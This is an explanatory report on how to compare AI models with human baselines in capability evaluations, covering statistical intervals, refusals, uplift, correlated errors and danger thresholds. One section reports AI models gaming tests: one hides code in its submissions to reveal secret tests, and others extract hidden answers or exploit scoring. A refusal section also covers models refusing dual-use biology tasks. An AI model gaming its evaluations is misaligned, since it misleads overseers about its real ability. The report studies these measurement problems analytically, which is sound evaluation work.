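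The guideline recommends that, where possible, trials include a placebo group as well as the new and established drugs. The copying rule can serve as the placebo here. The engineers' programs beat it by only 0.06 on average, so with a margin of 0.07, a program that scored worse than the rule could count as matching the engineers. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) is a draft meant to replace the current guideline.

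### Why extra model runs can't replace baseline builds

Model runs are cheap and expert builds are expensive, so it's tempting to do hundreds of the former and a handful of the latter. But the two terms under the square root add up, and more model runs shrink only one of them. With six builds and ten runs, the baseline's term is 0.00107 and the model's is 0.00036. Even an unlimited number of runs would leave three quarters of the total in place. If the means and standard deviations stay the same, the intervals are:

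| Baseline builds | Model runs | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | -0.03 to 0.15 | Matches |
| 6 | 1,000 | -0.02 to 0.14 | Matches |
| 20 | 10 | 0.01 to 0.11 | Exceeds |

Fourteen more builds would settle a question that 990 more model runs can't.

The builds also have to be independent. If two engineers had each directed three of the six builds, their habits would affect every score, and the utility would know little about what a third engineer would achieve. The formula would still treat the six builds as independent and give an interval that is too narrow.

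Evaluators often have only one reference program. Its score is fixed, so the baseline's term drops out of the formula, and the interval, which now reflects only the model's ten runs, shrinks to ±0.043. If the utility had kept only the program that scored 0.58, the model would be clearly better, with a lead of 0.10 (interval 0.06 to 0.14). If it had kept only the program that scored 0.73, the model would be clearly worse, trailing by 0.05 (interval -0.09 to -0.01).

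Both results are correct for the program concerned, but neither supports a claim about engineers who use coding agents, because nobody can estimate from a single program how different the next engineer's would have been. The utility should say only that the model's programs outscored a named reference solution on a named test.

All these intervals also apply to only one grid and one year. To claim that a model forecasts demand well in general, evaluators need to test it on many grids, and the choice of grids adds uncertainty. Kwa and colleagues account for this kind of uncertainty in their time horizons by repeatedly resampling groups of related tasks, then tasks within those groups, then individual runs. In *OWE-Bench*, scores varied far more between tasks than between runs of the same task, so running each task more times would barely have narrowed the intervals.

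When both sides attempt the same tasks, evaluators should take the difference on each task before averaging. In *OWE-Bench*, the interval for Claude Fable 5.2's average is 46.2% to 63.0%, and the interval for OpenAI's second-place GPT-6 Astra is 36.5% to 51.9%. These intervals overlap, but much of their width comes from some tasks being hard for both models. Compared task by task, Fable leads by 10.4 points, with an interval of 3.7 to 17.1, entirely above zero.

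### The share of people a model beats

Another way to describe a result is to count how many baseline attempts the model outscored:

$$P = \frac{\text{baseline attempts that score below the model's mean}}{\text{all baseline attempts}}$$

The model's mean score of 0.68 beats five of the six engineers' scores, so $P$ is 83%. If the scores follow normal distributions, a single run beats a randomly chosen engineer's program with probability $\Phi(0.06/\sqrt{0.08^2 + 0.06^2}) = \Phi(0.6)$, or about 73%, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. The 73% is more relevant to a company that plans to run the model once.

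Some benchmarks instead report a share of tasks, which can be mistaken for a share of experts. *CO-Bench* (2025), a set of 36 optimization problems, let its human experts use any tools, including AI. Its "Above Human" figure is the share of problems on which a model beats the human result within 30 minutes. A model could score 60% on this measure without being better than 60% of experts.

*ABC-Bench*, the 2026 biosecurity benchmark whose biologists worked without AI, does publish the share of people. Its experts spent 175 hours on three tasks. In one, they designed DNA fragments that a laboratory could order and join together, and in another, they programmed a liquid-handling robot. The third, about the safety screening of DNA orders, is dual-use, meaning that the skill could serve harmful as well as legitimate ends.

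| Task | Experts | Mean expert score |
|---|---|---|
| DNA fragment design | 12 | 0.33 |
| Screening (dual-use) | 13 | 0.22 |
| Liquid-handling robot | 9 | 0.20 |

According to the paper, every tested model outperformed the median expert on all three tasks. On the screening task, this can only refer to models that answered, because three of the eight refused every attempt and a fourth refused so often that the paper gives no score for it.

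On fragment design, Claude Opus 4 averaged 0.71, higher than seven of the twelve experts (the 58th percentile). Its score beat the expert median, but calling the model better than expert biologists would be misleading, because the other five did as well or better. The sample is also small. If the twelve were drawn at random from a larger pool of similar experts, the 95% interval for the share of that pool scoring below 0.71 would run from about 28% to 85%.

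The median was extremely low. Kimi K2.5 scored 0.75 and was at the 58th percentile, while Qwen3.5 scored 0.76 and was at the 92nd, so four of the twelve experts must have scored about 0.75. Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score but was also at the 92nd percentile, so one expert must have had a perfect score too. These five experts account for the whole group's mean, since $(4 \times 0.75 + 1)/12$ is 0.33. The other seven must have scored close to zero, so the median was also close to zero, and almost any partly correct answer would have beaten it.

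Most of these biologists could probably design DNA fragments. *ABC-Bench* says that the format may not have brought out their full ability, because they had to write a Python program for work that experts would normally do by hand or with a dedicated design tool. Several submissions contained coding errors, although all participants had at least two years' experience with Python. The paper recommends letting people use their usual tools, even when these differ from the model's, and suggests that early feedback would have led some participants to spend more time checking their answers.

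The experts' instructions for the fragment task also gave more guidance on method than the models' final version, which the researchers had revised repeatedly to get the models' best performance. The scores are good evidence that models beat many biologists at writing such programs unaided, but poor evidence of how models compare with biologists who use ordinary design software, and even poorer for biologists who use a coding agent.

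### The best of several attempts

The highest of several scores is usually well above their average. The best of the model's ten runs has an expected score of about 0.77. If the utility compared that with the engineers' mean of 0.62, the model's lead would grow from 0.06 to 0.15 only because it had ten chances. If the utility compared the best of six attempts on each side, the expected scores would be about 0.76 for the model and 0.72 for the engineers. That lead of about 0.04 is smaller than the 0.06 difference between the means because the engineers' scores vary more.

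In *OWE-Bench*, taking the best of eight runs on each task added 13.7 to 18.3 points for the seven strongest models. But picking that run requires the hidden test scores, which a customer wouldn't have. When Cole and colleagues instead picked the run that scored highest on the examples the model could see, the hidden score rose by 6.4 points over a randomly chosen run, about half the gain from picking with the hidden scores.

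To credit a model for repeated attempts, an evaluator can therefore let it choose one submission using visible data, score only that submission, and count the cost of every attempt. McCaslin and colleagues ask evaluators to justify summarizing human performance with a statistic that is neither the mean nor the one they report for the model. *TasteVal* compares the best expert with a model's average, so it would need such a justification.

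### Unequal time and money

A result can reverse when the time limit changes. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built from scientists' requests, reports that RE-Bench's agents outscored human experts when both had two hours but fell behind when both had eight, because people gained more from the extra time. A claim that RE-Bench shows models do or don't beat experts therefore needs to include the time limit. RE-Bench's experts could also use AI tools, which makes them a human-AI baseline by this report's definition. Kwa and colleagues note that access to these tools may have raised the human scores.

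The time limit can also change how models rank. Cole and colleagues ran six models at limits ranging from 1/128 of each task's normal time to the full amount. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every limit up to one eighth of the normal time, but Fable led by 10 points with the full time.

Telling a model it has more time can raise its score even if it usually doesn't use the extra time. When the researchers told Claude Opus 5.5 that it had eight hours instead of four to design an aircraft, its score rose by 14.3 points, although 38 of the 48 eight-hour runs finished within four hours.

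Cost can matter more than a small difference in score. In *OWE-Bench*, GPT-6 Astra averaged 44.2% at $235 per attempt, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 41.2% at $52. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* expresses such a trade-off by crediting a method with an efficiency gain if it is non-inferior and reliably uses less of at least one resource, such as computing time or human reviews. The utility can't claim that its model forecasts better than the engineers, but it can claim that the model matches them at a lower cost if the model's runs are consistently cheaper.

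### Refusals

A model that refuses a task may still be able to do it, so evaluators have to decide how to score refusals. *ABC-Bench* leaves refused attempts out of its averages. The last column below shows roughly what the averages on the fragment task would be if each refusal counted as zero.

| Model | Refused | Score without refusals | Percentile | Score with refusals as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
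| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0.96 | 92nd | 0.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 1.00 | 92nd | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 0.91 | 92nd | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 52% | 0.71 | 58th | 0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 0.70 | 58th | 0.35 |

Claude Opus 4.6 has either the best score in the table or a middling one, depending on whether refusals count as failures. A biologist who wants help with ordinary laboratory work should count them, because a refusal leaves the work undone. Someone assessing what the model could do if a user got around its safeguards should exclude refusals or, better, test a version that doesn't refuse. Excluding refusals can still mislead if the model refuses some kinds of request more than others, because the average then covers an easier or harder set of tasks than the experts faced.

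### Runs that break the rules

Rule-breaking is harder to score, because a model can get a perfect result by cheating. Suppose the model follows the rules in eight of its ten runs and averages 0.68 on them, but in the other two it finds the fifth year's records online and scores 1.00. Its overall average is 0.74 if the utility accepts those two runs, 0.68 if it discards them and 0.54 if it scores them as zero. The engineers scored 0.62, so the model beats them under the first two methods and falls short under the third.

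Evaluators should settle this before they see any results. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, recommends stating exactly which rules will be enforced in the task instructions, then checking the transcripts for violations. Evaluators may be able to find and discard violating runs by hand if they are rare, but CAISI suggests automatically marking them as failures if they are common. CAISI also found faults in its own instructions. In one case, they banned looking up any additional information about a software flaw, even though CAISI staff thought it was reasonable to download the software's source code.

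In *OWE-Bench*, Cole and colleagues found attempts to exploit the task or its scoring in 38 of 2,912 runs. Only eight of these runs had earned any points. Setting those eight scores to zero made little difference, lowering no model's average by more than 0.13 points.

It mattered enormously when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested in the same harness. The model's 50% time horizon depends on how METR treats those runs:

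| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Counting the runs in which the model cheated as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Counting them as failures may understate its ability, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it without cheating. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, based on the model's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend.

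METR also thinks the wording of the task and the harness's prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might get a different horizon from the same model and tasks. METR uses software and manual checks to find suspicious runs, and has several human reviewers check them before it changes any scores.

A human-AI baseline needs the same checks as the model's runs. An engineer may submit a program without noticing that the coding agent downloaded the held-out year's data. An undetected download would raise the baseline and make a model that didn't use that data look worse.

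## What a pass supports

If the evaluators have checked both sides for cheating and applied the margin they chose in advance, a pass supports the narrow claim that, on this task and under these limits, the model alone did as well as these people did with the tools they had.

It's tempting to claim more, for instance that the model has reached human level, that people add nothing to it, that it gives people uplift, or that it has crossed a danger threshold. All four claims need further evidence. Say the utility takes over a second grid, where rooftop solar panels make demand much harder to forecast, and gets these scores (again invented):

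| Who writes the forecasting program | Score |
|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 0.40 |
| Engineer with the old model | 0.62 |
| New model alone | 0.65 |
| Engineer with the new model | 0.78 |

The baseline is the 0.62 that engineers reached with the old model, so the new model passes with 0.65, assuming the scores are averages over enough builds that luck no longer matters. An evaluator who only tested for a pass would have measured these two scores and wouldn't know the other two.

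### Human level at what?

As on the first grid, whether the new model is at "human level" depends on which tools the engineer has.

The phrase also covers parts of the job that the score doesn't measure. An engineer who delivers a forecasting program has to write code that colleagues can maintain, but the program is scored only on the share of hours it forecasts accurately. METR studied how much such omissions matter on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from open-source software projects. In each task, a model gets a description of a problem and has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests, most of which come from the original human fix.

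METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written changes to three projects. Of these, 265 had passed the automated tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. METR also gave them 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had accepted years before, and they approved only 68% of those.

To allow for this inconsistency, METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose changes the maintainers accept 34% of the time scores 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated score, compared with 34.9 points without it.

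METR's error estimates don't account for uncertainty in the 68% approval rate. That rate comes from only 47 human fixes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. Working back from METR's two gaps gives an adjusted gap of about 16 points if the rate is 54% and 29 points if it is 80%. The gap is therefore very likely real, but its size is less certain than the 24-point figure suggests.

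Some rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code, while others worked but didn't meet the project's standards. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their changes after a review. METR also thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. The maintainers worked without their usual automated checks, but METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models.

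METR used three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.7 and 4.5), Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5. These models are now old (the newest came out in September 2025), so the study can't be used to estimate the size of today's gap. METR found that automated scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance, but the difference was only weakly significant and mostly disappeared when METR included only models that had been the best available at release.

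METR's *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation*, an earlier and much smaller check, found a similar result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human-written tests in 38% of its attempts at 18 tasks, but METR's staff judged none of the 15 changes they reviewed ready to use. They estimated that even the changes that passed needed another 26 minutes of work on average, compared with the average of 1.3 hours the original developers had taken for the whole task.

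The utility can cheaply run its own version of the maintainer study. It could mix the new model's programs with those its engineers built, remove anything that identifies the author, and ask the team that would maintain them which ones it would accept. The engineers' programs have to be included because the utility might otherwise count ordinary disagreement between reviewers against the model.

### When a fail is wrong

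Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks from the same benchmark, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details, so many correct solutions failed. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the task description, so a model could fix the problem and still fail because it gave its function a different name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

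These percentages describe tasks that a strong model often failed, so they would be too high for the whole benchmark. Still, 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, or 16% of all 500, and a model that solved every other task would score about 84% and appear to have hit a limit.

METR's reviewers found far fewer cases of tests failing valid changes. They reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid change for only one task. This is compatible with OpenAI's result because OpenAI deliberately picked suspicious tasks, and a change that fails a bad test can still be bad itself. METR's sample is also small enough that the true rate could be as high as 19%.

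OpenAI recommended that developers switch to the SWE-bench Pro benchmark, but later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. Some tests missed part of the requested feature, so incomplete solutions could pass. OpenAI has an interest in the result because these benchmarks score some of its models, but it published examples that others can check.

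On the electricity task, if the scorer requires local time but the brief doesn't say so, a good program that uses universal time could score close to zero and wrongly fail. Before reporting that a model fell short, evaluators should read some of its failed attempts and check whether an engineer with the same brief could have made the same choice.

### Whether people still add something

On the solar grid, an engineer with the new model scores 0.13 higher than the model alone, which means about 1,140 more hours a year with an accurate forecast. If the utility dismissed its engineers because the model had passed, it would lose those accurate forecasts.

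*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and combine experiments on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.53$) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone ($g = -0.35$, interval -0.52 to -0.18). Their 2024 review of mostly older systems found the same pattern. The combination did comparatively well when people and AI handled different parts of the task, although this is only a correlation.

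Only 171 of the 1,955 effects in the analysis come from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so the rest can't show whether the person added anything. Results also varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor forecast for any one company. Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process, and they call this a sanity check.

How people use the model matters too. In the 2026 pilot study *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, people fell into three styles of working with AI. One group, the "Validators", forecast worse than both the AI alone and people without AI. Reasoning ability predicted how well people forecast alone, but not how well they did with AI. If this holds up in a larger study, the utility can't assume that its best unaided forecaster will also get the most out of the new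 model.

Luo and colleagues report that people in the successful *AgentDS* teams judged when a result wasn't good enough, worked out why, and told the AI what to try next. These are participants' own descriptions, and the competition didn't test whether this way of working caused their success. But the descriptions suggest that an evaluator who wants to know whether people still contribute should let them direct the work from the start, because asking them only to approve a finished program is a much weaker test.

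### The arithmetic of uplift

On the solar grid, the new model's uplift, the gain it gives engineers over their old tools, is 0.78 - 0.62, or 0.16. The comparison behind the pass was 0.65 - 0.62, or 0.03, which is a different quantity. The two are related as follows:

$$\underbrace{T_{\text{new}} - T_{\text{old}}}_{\text{uplift: } 0.16} = \underbrace{(T_{\text{new}} - A_{\text{new}})}_{\text{what the person adds: } 0.13} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{new}} - T_{\text{old}})}_{\text{lead over the baseline: } 0.03}$$

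Here $T$ is the score of a person working with a model, and $A$ is the score of a model alone. Evaluators can't calculate the uplift from the lead without measuring what the person adds. The lead isn't guaranteed to be a minimum for the uplift, because the experiments in *AutoAnalysis* show that a person often makes the model's result worse.

A model can therefore pass without giving any uplift, or fail and still give a lot:

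| New model alone | Engineer with it | Result against 0.62 | Uplift over the old model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.78 | Pass | 0.16 |
| 0.65 | 0.60 | Pass | -0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.72 | Fail | 0.10 |

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) helps explain the last row by showing how a weak tool can be valuable to someone who already knows something. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If either of them flags a patient, the chance of disease is about 7%, too low to justify a risky treatment. If both do and their errors are independent, the chance is about 83%, which can justify it.

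If the AI provides only information that an expert already has, it may be very useful to a novice and nearly useless to the expert. Anyone reporting an uplift figure therefore needs to specify who the participants were as well as which tools they used.

A claim about uplift also needs to specify the starting point, as a claim about hours saved does. The new model's uplift is 0.38 instead of 0.16 when the comparison is with an engineer who has no AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label, partly because researchers use it for different questions and partly because the word presupposes an improvement.

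Performance without AI is getting harder to measure. McCaslin and colleagues point out that search engines now include AI, and that control-group participants can use commercial AI tools after hours. If a quarter of the engineers in the "no AI" group secretly used the old model, the group would average 0.455 instead of 0.40, and the measured uplift would shrink from 0.38 to 0.325. In a study of a dangerous ability, that error would make the model look safer than it is.

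### When the reference and the model are related

So far, the engineers' program has served as an independent standard. It isn't independent if they built it with the model under test, or with a model from the same developer or trained on the same data. The program and the model under test then have shared lineage. Evaluators sometimes want the same model in both the baseline and the test, for instance to isolate what a person adds, but shared lineage is a problem when they want to know how good the model is.

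Suppose the old and new models come from one developer, and both use a formula for solar output that is inaccurate on partly cloudy days, which the engineers don't notice. If the mistake lowers the reference score by 0.10, engineers using another developer's model would have scored 0.72, and the new model's 0.65 would have failed because it fell short by more than the allowed margin of 0.05. Comparing the new model with the reference doesn't reveal the mistake because it lowers both scores. The real demand records at least show that both programs miss many hours. If a related model had also written the tests, they might contain the same mistake and count the wrong answers as right.

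Programs written by different agents share mistakes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people each wrote the same radar-processing program. This time, coding agents from several developers wrote it, in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed all 200 acceptance tests, and the researchers ran those programs on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if their errors had been independent.

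The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and with several agents, and 200 acceptance tests had not caught it. Ron and colleagues studied only one specification and made one program per combination of agent, model and language, so the exact numbers would change if the study were repeated.

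*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It gives the usual correlation for human forecasters as 0.1 to 0.3. The models are older and were forecasting events, so the 0.77 correlation may not apply to electricity programs.

Building the reference with another company's model removes only some of the risk that it shares the evaluated model's mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Sharing a developer was associated with only 2 more percentage points of agreement, or 7 in a larger set of 349 models. More accurate models agreed more on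 their mistakes, even across companies, so switching developers may help less as models improve.

Models don't always do better on tasks written by a related model. In *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use external software tools, models scored on average only 0.5 points higher on tasks written by a model from their own family, though one model gained 28 points and another lost 19. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, found a more consistent bias in translation. On average, each of three models ranked itself first when it both wrote the texts and judged the translations. The bias was much smaller when an independent program did the scoring.

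A model may also have seen the reference solution itself. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview on SWE-bench Verified and found that each could reproduce details of some original fixes or task descriptions. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. A pass on such a task may mean that the model remembers the answer.

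The easiest remedy is to write tests from the task description before anyone writes the program, which takes almost no extra work. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had models write tests for programs with known faults. Tests that a model wrote after producing faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, while tests written without the code caught 25%, so even the better method missed three quarters of them.

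Combining several programs also reduces failures. When Ron and colleagues let three programs vote on each answer, average failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found that, across 224 problems and twelve models, voting delivered 43% to 44% of the gain that independent errors would have allowed, and under 30% when all the programs came from one model. The utility could take the median of three forecasts from programs built with models from three different developers, but it would have to build two more programs and maintain all three.

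Human review is the most expensive option. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 flagged tasks, for a total of 1,430 reviews. Using people doesn't guarantee independent errors either, since the human programmers in the 1986 experiment failed together more often than chance would predict. If the utility has only a little expert time, it should use it on the cases where the reference and the model agree but both miss the real demand, because those are where a shared mistake would show up.

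### Passes and fails in a safety decision

A danger threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or government has decided to require stronger safeguards. A pass on a related task is evidence that a model may be near that threshold. The evidence is weaker the more often a model without the dangerous ability would also pass.

Suppose evaluators think beforehand that there is a 10% chance that a model has the ability. With thorough elicitation, a model that has it would pass 90% of the time, and one that lacks it would pass 30% of the time, because the test is easier than the real activity. Bayes' rule gives the chance after a pass:

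$$P(\text{able} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.3} = 0.25$$

The same calculation works for the other outcomes:

| Result | Chance that the model has the ability |
|---|---|
| Pass | 25% |
| Fail after thorough elicitation | 1.6% |
| Fail after poor elicitation | 5.8% |
| Refusal | 10% |

In the table, poor elicitation is assumed to lower the pass rates to 50% and 10%. Able and unable models are assumed to refuse equally often, so a refusal doesn't change the chance that a model is able.

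Safeguards are worth using when the probability of danger exceeds their cost divided by the harm they would prevent. If that ratio is 5%, the evaluators should use the safeguards after a pass, a refusal or a poorly elicited fail, and can leave them off only after a thorough fail. These probabilities are invented, and in practice nobody knows them well, but the ordering doesn't depend much on the exact values.

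Elicitation can decide whether a model passes. In *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering*, Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) list scores for Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench that range from 58.0% to 79.8% depending on the harness. Against a baseline of 70%, the same model would fail in one harness and pass in another. They work for Tessl, which develops harnesses and so benefits if people think harnesses matter, but the scores come from a public leaderboard. A developer that reports a fail as reassuring should therefore say how many harnesses it tried.

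One argument for treating a pass as a reason for precaution is that trials with people are slow. Evaluators can test a model alone in days, but a trial with people requires recruitment, training and expert grading, and the model may be in wide use before the trial ends. Testing the model alone also leaves out what people would add. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) argues that looking only at the AI would greatly underestimate the risk of misuse, because a misuser and a model work as a team. On the solar grid, the model alone scores 0.65 and the team scores 0.78.

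Critics can reply that a pass overstates the risk. Evaluators choose tasks that they can score quickly and cleanly, and real harm usually also takes materials, practical skill and time. Trials with people have had very different results. A table in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) lists a study in which 57 novices working only on computers were about four times as accurate with AI, and a laboratory study of eight people that found no evidence of uplift. Eight people are too few to rule out a moderate effect, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

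The paper's trial involved 527 teams, and 67 specialists took part in a double-blind assessment. The trial compared its results directly with a danger threshold. They were below the threshold overall but slightly above it in the radiological area. An evaluator couldn't have reached either finding from a pass by the model alone. But few organizations can run a trial of that size for every release.

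*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) questions whether such trials should aim for a yes-or-no answer. It recommends describing in detail how AI changes what people do, because regulators and designers don't currently need a single answer. Such a description is a good way to find out which safeguard would help, but a developer that has promised stronger protections above a threshold still needs to decide whether its model is above it.

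There is also a dispute about which baseline a model should be compared with. If the old model is already on sale, withholding the new one lowers a person's score from 0.78 to 0.62, a difference of only 0.16. That favours comparing each model with the tools people already have, but small increases add up. With a limit of 0.25 per release, the old model's uplift of 0.22 and the new model's 0.16 would both be acceptable, although together they raise a person's score by 0.38. Evaluators need a comparison with current tools to see what a restriction would achieve now, and one with a fixed baseline, such as the "2023 level online resources" that McCaslin and colleagues cite, to see how much the risk has grown in total.

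Much of the disagreement about precaution can be avoided if the first response to a pass takes little effort and is reversible. A developer could limit access to a dangerous ability and monitor its use during a trial with people, then relax the limits if the trial finds little uplift. The developer should be much slower to relax them because of a fail, unless outside evaluators have tried hard to make the model succeed and have read its failed attempts.

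## Why the baseline is neither a floor nor a ceiling

A pass means that a model reached a particular score, and it is only as impressive as that score. The way evaluators build baselines does not justify treating one as a floor, the least that competent work achieves, or as a ceiling, the most that anyone can achieve. Scoring above the baseline therefore does not show that a model is competent or that it has nothing left to improve, though some readers draw one of these conclusions.

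### Three scores in order

Let $R$ be the reference solution's score, $A$ the best score that people could reach with the tools available today, and $O$ the optimum, the best score that any solution could reach. If luck plays no part in the scores, they come in this order:

$$R \le A \le O$$

People built the reference with current tools, so the best score people can reach with those tools, $A$, is at least $R$, and it can't exceed the optimum, $O$. Evaluators rarely know $A$ or $O$, and the reference shows only that $R$ is attainable.

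The best achievable score can also be lower than a perfect one. To score 1 on the electricity task, a program would have to foresee every factory breakdown, so even the best possible forecaster would predict some hours wrongly.

On the solar grid, the engineers' baseline was 0.62 and the new model scored 0.65. Those two scores are compatible with very different situations:

| | Reference | Model | Best with current tools | Optimum |
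|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little left to gain | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| A lot left to gain | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

In the first situation, the model has little room left to improve. In the second, the best possible program would accurately forecast 27 more hours in every 100. The utility can rule out the first situation only because it also tested an engineer working with the new model, and that engineer scored 0.78.

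A pass can also make the reference obsolete. Once the utility can buy the new model, its engineers can submit the model's program unchanged, so $A$ is at least 0.65.

### Competent people can score below the baseline

How well a reference solution performs depends on how much time its builders had. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model speeds up a kernel, a small routine that does much of a program's heavy computation. Anthropic equates a 4-fold speedup with one hour of skilled human work, a 200-fold speedup with eight hours and a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours. By these estimates, if two equally competent experts worked for one hour and eight hours, the second expert's code would run 50 times as fast as the first's. A model's 100-fold speedup would be 25 times the one-hour baseline but only half the eight-hour one.

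The result also depends on which human work the model is compared with. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a comparison based on its researchers' sessions with Claude Code. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's move was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

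Anthropic presents the 64% figure as a way to track progress between models and warns that it isn't a like-for-like comparison with people. An evaluator who ignored the warning could report that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff, even though most of the lead came from how the moments were selected.

Vague instructions can also lower the quality of a reference solution, and a stronger expert can raise it. So a model that beats the reference may have beaten work rushed through in an afternoon or a specialist's best work over a week, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

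A pass also doesn't guarantee a minimum standard on similar work. In one forecasting task from Anthropic's suite of AI research tasks, an error below 5.3 counts as equal to 40 hours of human effort. Claude Opus 4.7 passed with 4.78 and Claude Mythos 5 with 4.51. Claude Opus 5, which came out later and scores about the same as Mythos 5 on Anthropic's overall index, failed with 5.68. A company that had tested Opus 4.7 therefore couldn't have safely assumed that every newer Claude model would pass.

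Longer projects can expose weaknesses that short tests miss. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on Anthropic's short, automated biology tests. Anthropic then gave each model 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that attach to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical related one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one run and none in the other, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work. Three runs are too few to rank the models, but they show that good scores on the short tests didn't guarantee a usable result.

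METR found a similar unevenness when it tested Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, and Anthropic published the findings in the model's system card. Mythos 5.1 did particularly well in a contest to train a small language model quickly, where it could measure its progress at every step. It performed below expert level on an open-ended research report and on a test of conceptual reasoning. METR thinks Anthropic may have optimized the model's training for tasks like the speed contest, which would make the contest result an even worse guide to the model's other abilities.

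Evaluators can check for this with little extra work by adding easier variants of the task. The utility could run the model's solar-grid program on a grid without solar panels, or withhold the data from one weather station. If the program does badly on either variant, its 0.65 probably depends on some peculiarity of the original data.

### Questions that no expert solved

BioMysteryBench, a set of questions about real biological data, is a good test of whether a human baseline is a ceiling. Its questions include which gene researchers switched off in a group of samples and which organ some cells came from. The answers come from how the data were produced or from separate checks, such as a laboratory test for a virus. A question can therefore have a known answer even if no expert can work it out from the data.

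In Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026), up to five specialists attempted each of 99 questions. Between them, the specialists solved 76 and failed to solve the other 23. Mythos Preview was right in about 30% of its attempts at those 23, so the panel's combined result was not a ceiling on the model's performance.

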